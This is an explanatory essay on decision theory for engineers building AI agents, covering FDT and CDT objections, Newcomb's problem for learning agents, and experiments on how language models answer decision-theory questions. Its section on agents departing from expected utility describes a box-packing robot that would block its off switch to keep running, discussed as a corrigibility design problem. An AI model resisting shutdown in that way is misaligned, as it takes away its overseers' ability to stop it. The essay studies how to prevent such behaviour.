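They also say that nobody should pose a decision problem without specifying how agents come to be in it. An engineer would want to know this, because if she thought there was even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the predictor was a fraud who always planted a bomb, taking Left would cost her about $1,000 on average and she should program the robot to take Right. Some of the horror people feel at taking Left may come from a sensible doubt that any predictor could be so reliable. MacAskill's case stipulates that the predictor is that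 reliable, but we can't be sure that people set their doubt aside when they judge the case.

Wolfgang Schwarz's best case against FDT challenges the claim that agents who follow it do better than those who follow CDT. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have them. If a man with the same kind of father follows CDT instead, he has no children and is happier.

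Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. They could say that Schwarz's case is unfair because the outcome also depends on what the father did. They discuss a similar difficulty, a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of a particular FDT follower. She always loses this game, and they suggest comparing her with a CDT follower who has to avoid acting like a copy of himself. By that standard, we should compare Schwarz's man with a CDT follower whose father also followed CDT, and who would probably not exist. But they admit that they have no general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into a matching problem for another.

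An engineer designing a line of machines that each build the next would want them to reason like Schwarz's man, because otherwise the line would end. An engineer programming only the latest machine, whose predecessors already exist, would not want it to reason that way. Schwarz and his opponents each have a comparison that favours their side, and "fairness" is not yet defined precisely enough for us to decide which comparison to use.

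MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems compute the same function. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly where ours would not. It may be doing the same sums in a different notation, or different sums. FDT can't be applied without an answer, because it treats two outputs as linked only if they depend on the same function. This is a smaller problem for an engineer who has copied a program herself than for an agent guessing how a stranger predicted it.

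### Agents that depart from expected utility on purpose

So far the engineer has wanted the agent to win as much as possible. People who build artificial agents often want other things as well, such as being able to switch them off. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises the assumption that engineers should design and analyse AI systems as maximisers of expected utility. The paper argues that expected utility theory is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency. It is insufficient because it doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable, so an agent that wanted only to cover the Earth in mail-sorting machines could satisfy every axiom. It is unnecessary, the paper argues, because an agent's preferences can be coherent within each task even when no single utility function can represent them all.

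The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a design of this kind for agents that do not resist shutdown. Imagine a robot that packs boxes. If its owner switches it off tonight it will have packed 10, and if she lets it run until tomorrow it will have packed 20. The robot could spend some time blocking its off switch, which would mean packing one box fewer in either case but would raise its chance of running until tomorrow from 50% to 90%:

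| | Boxes if switched off tonight | Boxes if it runs until tomorrow | Expected number of boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Blocks the switch | 9 | 19 | 18 |

A robot that maximises the expected number of boxes will block its off switch. Thornley would give the robot no preference between running for a shorter or longer time, and have it compare options separately for each length of time. Blocking the switch is worse whether the robot stops tonight or tomorrow, so it leaves the switch alone.

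This design violates completeness, the axiom of expected utility theory that an agent comparing any two options must either prefer one or be indifferent between them. Thornley's robot has no preference between stopping tonight after packing 10 boxes and stopping tomorrow after packing 20, but it is not indifferent between them. If it were, it would prefer 11 boxes tonight to 20 tomorrow, since it prefers 11 tonight to 10 tonight, but it has no preference there either. No assignment of utilities can represent this, because if 10 boxes tonight and 20 tomorrow had the same utility, 11 tonight would have a higher utility than both.

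There is also a money-pump argument against incomplete preferences. Suppose the robot is due to pack 11 boxes and stop tonight. Someone offers to let it pack 20 boxes and stop tomorrow instead, and then offers to exchange that for packing 10 boxes and stopping tonight. The robot has no preference in either exchange, so it may accept both and end up packing one box fewer than originally planned. An engineer can prevent this by programming the robot never to accept an option it ranks below one it has already given up. It would then turn down the second exchange. Tan and colleagues likewise hold that an agent can avoid exploitation without preferences that fit a utility function.

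Even if the rule sometimes failed, the engineer would have lost a box, and she might gladly accept that loss in exchange for a robot she can switch off. Whether training can produce such preferences is a separate question.

### Whether an engineer should care that an axiom seems right

Completeness is less intuitive than transitivity. Even if it seemed just as obvious, that alone would not give an engineer who wanted to be able to switch off her robot a reason to make its preferences complete, because she is not trying to match philosophers' intuitions about preferences. If breaking an axiom makes an agent waste money or behave unpredictably, she should object to the waste or the unpredictability, and she can do that without thinking that rationality requires the axiom.

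The appeal of an axiom might still be evidence that breaking it would cause harm the designer has not noticed. This is more plausible for an axiom like transitivity, because people who find it compelling can quickly describe what may go wrong without it, so their intuition seems to reflect real problems. The evidence would be weaker for an axiom if nobody could describe a realistic situation in which breaking it did any harm.

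Tan and colleagues think that engineers should align AI systems with standards suited to the systems' social roles, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. This gives people's judgements a new use, as evidence of what they want from an assistant. For example, a financial assistant might work for a woman who has heard Savage's argument and still prefers Allais's answers. A good assistant would presumably choose as she would in both problems, even if Savage was right about rationality. A Quinean can accept this evidence, because what people want is an ordinary empirical matter.

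The engineer cannot avoid all questions about rational choice, since she has to choose between designs. Russell and Subramanian rank programs by their average utility across environments. This applies expected utility theory to her choice, even if the agent's own preferences violate the theory's axioms. Like ranking decision theories by their averages, it assumes that Savage was right in his dispute with Allais. An engineer who can build only one agent may instead prefer a design with a lower average that never fails badly.

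## What trained agents and language models show

An engineer who cannot decide between two designs could use training to choose. She could run a learning program through Newcomb's problem thousands of times, reward it with whatever it wins, and see which choice it learns to make. The result would be an observation, the kind of evidence a Quinean accepts. But what the program learns depends on how she sets up the predictor and the rewards.

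### Learning agents in Newcomb's problem

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. Many of these programs are value-based, which means they estimate the average reward for each action, usually take the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally try another at random in case the estimates are wrong.

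Suppose the open box holds $1 and the closed box holds $10 or nothing. A program currently takes only the closed box in 90% of rounds, chosen at random. The predictor can read the program but cannot foresee which rounds those will be, so he fills the closed box in 90% of rounds. One-boxing then earns $9 on average and two-boxing earns $10, so the program shifts towards two-boxing, and the predictor fills the box less often. Once the program one-boxes in only 10% of rounds, one-boxing earns $1 on average and two-boxing earns $2. Two-boxing is still $1 better, so the program keeps shifting until it nearly always two-boxes and earns about $1 a round. If it had one-boxed every time, it would have earned $10 a round.

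James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse proved a general result of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains that value-based learners in such environments can settle only on "ratifiable" policies, and may never reach the best policy. A policy is ratifiable if no other action would earn more when the predictor expects the agent to follow it. Always taking both boxes is ratifiable, but always taking one is not, because the box would be full and the agent could get another $1 by taking both.

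*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) helps to explain this result by describing the data that each theory needs. A follower of EDT can use records of what similar agents chose and received. A follower of CDT needs something like a randomised trial, in which somebody assigns agents actions that the predictor could not have foreseen. A value-based learner runs such a trial on itself whenever it picks an action at random, so it learns the reward for each action with the prediction held fixed.

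If the predictor could also foresee the random numbers, he would predict every choice correctly. One-boxing would then earn the same program $10 and two-boxing $1, so it would learn to one-box. Neither outcome shows which choice is rational, because the engineer determined the outcome when she decided what the predictor could see.

Aryal and colleagues built an agent that does take one box. It uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents that cannot give precise probabilities to some possibilities. The agent works out how badly each policy could turn out and follows the one with the best worst case. In the Newcomb test, a policy is a probability p of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α expects one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), so with the same $1 and $10 in the boxes, the average winnings are

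10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

If the predictor is 90% accurate, an agent that always one-boxes averages $9 and one that always two-boxes averages $2. The infra-Bayesian agent one-boxed when the accuracy was above 55% and two-boxed when it was below, which is the best policy according to the formula.

Aryal and colleagues gave this agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it did not discover one-boxing through training. They say that in this setting "there is nothing to be learned". They also say that the agent chooses correctly for the correct reason, whereas EDT one-boxes without modelling what causes what. We cannot tell this from the winnings, because EDT also switches at 55% and earns the same amount. A causal decision theorist could also accept the formula as an answer to which policy to install before the prediction.

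In another test by Aryal and colleagues, the infra-Bayesian agent does learn. It chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, one of which pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in "risky" worlds the player sometimes loses 1,000 on the better machine. The researchers measured regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best policy for someone who knows everything about the world. When 99% of worlds were risky, an ordinary Bayesian agent that started out 99% sure of being safe had a median regret of about 610, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate expectations. An engineer who cares most about avoiding disasters might still prefer the infra-Bayesian agent, but these results don't establish how much she should care about disasters.

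A training run can only apply the measure of success its designer has chosen, and one-boxers and two-boxers would choose different measures for Newcomb's problem. Some researchers nonetheless hope that a precise description of the problem will settle what counts as success. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes environments that use a copy of the agent to work out what the agent would do in other situations. It concludes that one-boxing is clearly the optimal strategy once Newcomb's problem is formalised in this way. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) criticises many decision theorists for holding strong opinions about which theory is best for the problem without ever specifying a measure of performance. It compares theories by their expected utility in an explicit causal model.

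### Training a language model to defect

Language models learn to predict text from large amounts of human writing, and developers often train them further by reinforcement learning (RL). Because these models can write out their reasoning and answer philosophical questions, researchers can check whether a reward changes only what a model chooses or also which theory it endorses. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports such an experiment on Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI.

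The model played Prisoner's Dilemmas against another instance of itself that had received the same instructions. In one of the 32 scenarios, two stalls at a fair must each keep the standard price or cut it. If both keep it, each gets 1 point, and if both cut it, each gets 0. If only one cuts it, that stall gets 2 points and the other loses 1. In some scenarios, a player who defected alone got 10 points instead of 2.

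The experimenters collected 16 answers to a scenario at a time, scored each by the points it would earn on average against the others, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If 90% of a large group cooperate, a cooperator scores 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 and a defector scores 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so training makes defection more common. This happens whatever the mix, even though each member would earn 1 point if all cooperated and nothing if all defected. At the start, the model's reasoning about the stalls included the dominance argument for slashing the price, but concluded that the two instances would choose alike and that it should hold the price. After 70 steps of training, its reasoning treated dominance as decisive, and it slashed the price.

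The training also changed the model's answers to abstract questions. When asked for the correct decision theory, the model named CDT 3.4 times as often as before. On 130 multiple-choice questions about attitudes to decision theory, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed in the opposite direction. Nobody had given the model a new argument for CDT. If the experimenters had instead scored each answer against an identical one, cooperating would have earned 1 point and defecting 0, so training would have favoured cooperation.

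The choices in the game are less informative than the answers to abstract questions, because EDT can recommend defecting here too. Two instances of a model may choose differently, since models generate text partly at random. If m is the probability that the other instance makes the same choice, cooperating is worth m − (1 − m) and defecting is worth 2(1 − m). EDT then recommends cooperating only if m is above 3/4, or above 11/12 when a lone defector gets 10 points instead of 2. An agent that has no idea how often it cooperates, and so considers every frequency equally likely, should put m at 2/3. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* notes that EDT would tell such an agent to defect, even when a lone defector gets only 2 points.

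The experimenters chose a simple set-up so that the effect would be easy to observe. They think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on anything so close to this dilemma, and they do not know how large the effect would be in ordinary training. Still, the experiment shows that a reward can make a model more favourable to a decision theory without giving any reason to think the theory is true.

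### Asking language models for verdicts

Those 130 questions belong to DTBench, a test that grew out of a dataset Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024. Another 407 questions measure how well models reason about accurate predictions of their own behaviour and about dealings with near copies of themselves (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). These capability questions have correct answers, which a second expert checked. Random guessing scores 40%, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 gets 98% right.

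The attitude questions, such as whether to one-box, have no objectively correct answers. According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, the main finding of the 2024 study was that models that did better on the capability questions, and on general tests of ability, were more likely to one-box. Anthropic found a similar pattern in 2026, writing in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that greater capability went with attitudes "more favorable to EDT" (quoted in Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, 2026).

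A score on the attitude questions is only a rough measure of which theory a model favours. Emery Cooper, who helped develop the test, looked at the questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT and set aside 16 that also measure something else. One of these is whether an AI assistant must warn its user that a program she wrote will learn to behave more as CDT recommends. Opus 4.7 answered "No" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could also think that no warning is necessary. EDT and FDT agree on 13 of the remaining 17 questions. A model that scores highly for EDT may therefore favour FDT. When the Kimi experimenters asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for their favourite theory, each chose FDT all 100 times.

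People have also put Newcomb's problem to models informally. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all one-box. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* repeated the test in early 2026 with seven newer models, which also one-boxed. All the models that answered a question about the Smoking Lesion recommended smoking. Together, these answers fit FDT, as well as versions of EDT that permit smoking but recommend one-boxing. The test was small, and its author warns that the word "personal" in the questions may have influenced the answers.

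The author then asked whether the models would change their answers if the closed box could hold $1,001 instead of $1 million. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two-boxing, and the others that answered did not. The author suggests that a model that switches was not reasoning from principle. But with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxing has an evidential expected value of 0.99 × $1,001, or about $991, and two-boxing has one of $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001, or about $1,010. A principled follower of EDT or FDT would therefore switch, unless the predictor was more than about 99.95% accurate. xAI's Grok calculated nearly the same values as DeepSeek and still recommended one box, which none of the three theories supports at 99% accuracy. It may have done so because one-boxing is the familiar answer to the original problem.

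Kundu and colleagues tested how models respond to being told how similar they are to another player. Nine models played a Prisoner's Dilemma with a similarity score between 0% and 100%, and each answered ten times at every score. Without a score, all but the oldest model nearly always defected. Six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and most of the change had happened by a score of 60% to 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in seven of ten answers, and less often as the score rose further.

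The six models behaved roughly as EDT recommends if the score is the probability that the other player makes the same choice. But some models responded just as readily to scores that meant nothing. Three sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Kundu and colleagues later told five models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored it, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%. Some models also cooperated less when the researchers described the score as a measure of difference instead of similarity. EDT does not recommend cooperating because of matching coin tosses, so the models may have been responding partly to the friendly sound of the word "similarity".

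### Whether a model's verdict adds evidence

Agreement between models and people would be some evidence that both were right if they judged cases independently, but models learn from texts that contain philosophers' verdicts and arguments. A comment on *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* points out that some models call the predictor "Omega", a name that most philosophers would not use but that is common on Less Wrong, where most users one-box. If a model learned to one-box from those users, its answer is not independent evidence for one-boxing. Another participant in the discussion found it surprising that, if this explanation were right, none of the answers mentioned functional decision theory or its relatives, which are also popular on the forum. That is a reason to doubt that the forum fully explains the models' answers, but they could also have learned to one-box from philosophers'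 arguments published elsewhere.

Asking the same model many times does not help, because its answers are not independent. Claude Fable 5's 100 answers in favour of FDT show only that it answers this question consistently. Different models do not give independent answers either, because their developers train them on much of the same text.

Later training adds another influence. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games and found that their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. The best predictor of a model's cooperation rate was the company that made it. Not all of these games are Newcomb-like, but the result makes it risky to treat a model's verdict as a product of reasoning alone. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, argue that language models can appear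 irrational because people judge them by standards other than the goals of their training. For example, a model that accurately reproduces a bad argument may be doing what its training rewarded.

The link between ability and one-boxing is more interesting than the verdicts themselves. Stanovich and West proposed that if people who understand a principle better are more willing to accept it, this counts in its favour. Something similar might hold for models, and the 407 capability questions measure understanding without assuming that either theory is correct. But more capable models may also be better at picking up the opinions in their training data, or their developers may have trained them differently. After training in Prisoner's Dilemmas had moved many of Kimi K2.6's attitudes towards CDT, it still answered just under 90% of the capability questions correctly. Evidently, a model can understand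 these problems well even when its preference between the theories comes from a scoring rule.

Researchers could reduce the problem of independence by training a model on text with all discussion of decision theory removed, then explaining Newcomb's problem to it. They could train several such models with different rewards and see whether the more capable ones still favoured one-boxing. If so, the pattern would be harder to attribute to philosophers' arguments. The models would still have learned from people's everyday reasoning about causes, predictions and promises, so they would be more like people who have never studied decision theory than like minds with a separate source of knowledge.

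Researchers can give models thousands of versions of a case without tiring them or letting one version influence the next, which is a clear advantage over using human participants. *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, a University of Latvia thesis, uses 64 problems that systematically vary the story and the payoffs. Tests like this can reveal when a verdict depends on something irrelevant, and the effect can be large. The trained version of Kimi K2.6 answered "yes" 18 times out of 20 when asked whether cooperating with a twin is irrational, but never when asked whether Less Wrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, although the forum's usual advice is to cooperate.

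A verdict that stayed the same under every rewording would better predict what the model will do, but it could still be wrong. Researchers have an answer key for the capability questions but not for the attitude questions, so Cummins's demand for calibration is as hard to meet for models as it is for philosophers. A model may also produce a good argument, such as DeepSeek's calculation for the $1,001 box. People can check that argument themselves, and it would be just as good if a person had made it.

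### Cases outside tests

All the choices described above came from experiments. MacDermott and colleagues predict that AI systems will often face Newcomb-like problems, because others can copy or inspect their code, which nobody can do with a person. Kundu and colleagues report that agents in a strategic interaction already often run on the same family of models, so one condition for a twin dilemma is common. But a shared model is not enough to create a twin dilemma, since the two agents may have different instructions and information.

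Such a case would also be hard to recognise from behaviour. Suppose two shops use the same model to set their prices, and both keep them high. Each agent may have reasoned that the other would make the same choice, which would be evidential reasoning. Or each may have learned that the other shop matches any price cut the next day, in which case CDT also recommends keeping the price high. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need to know what each agent had learned about the other, whether either could respond to the other's prices, and what the agents did when they knew a choice was their last.
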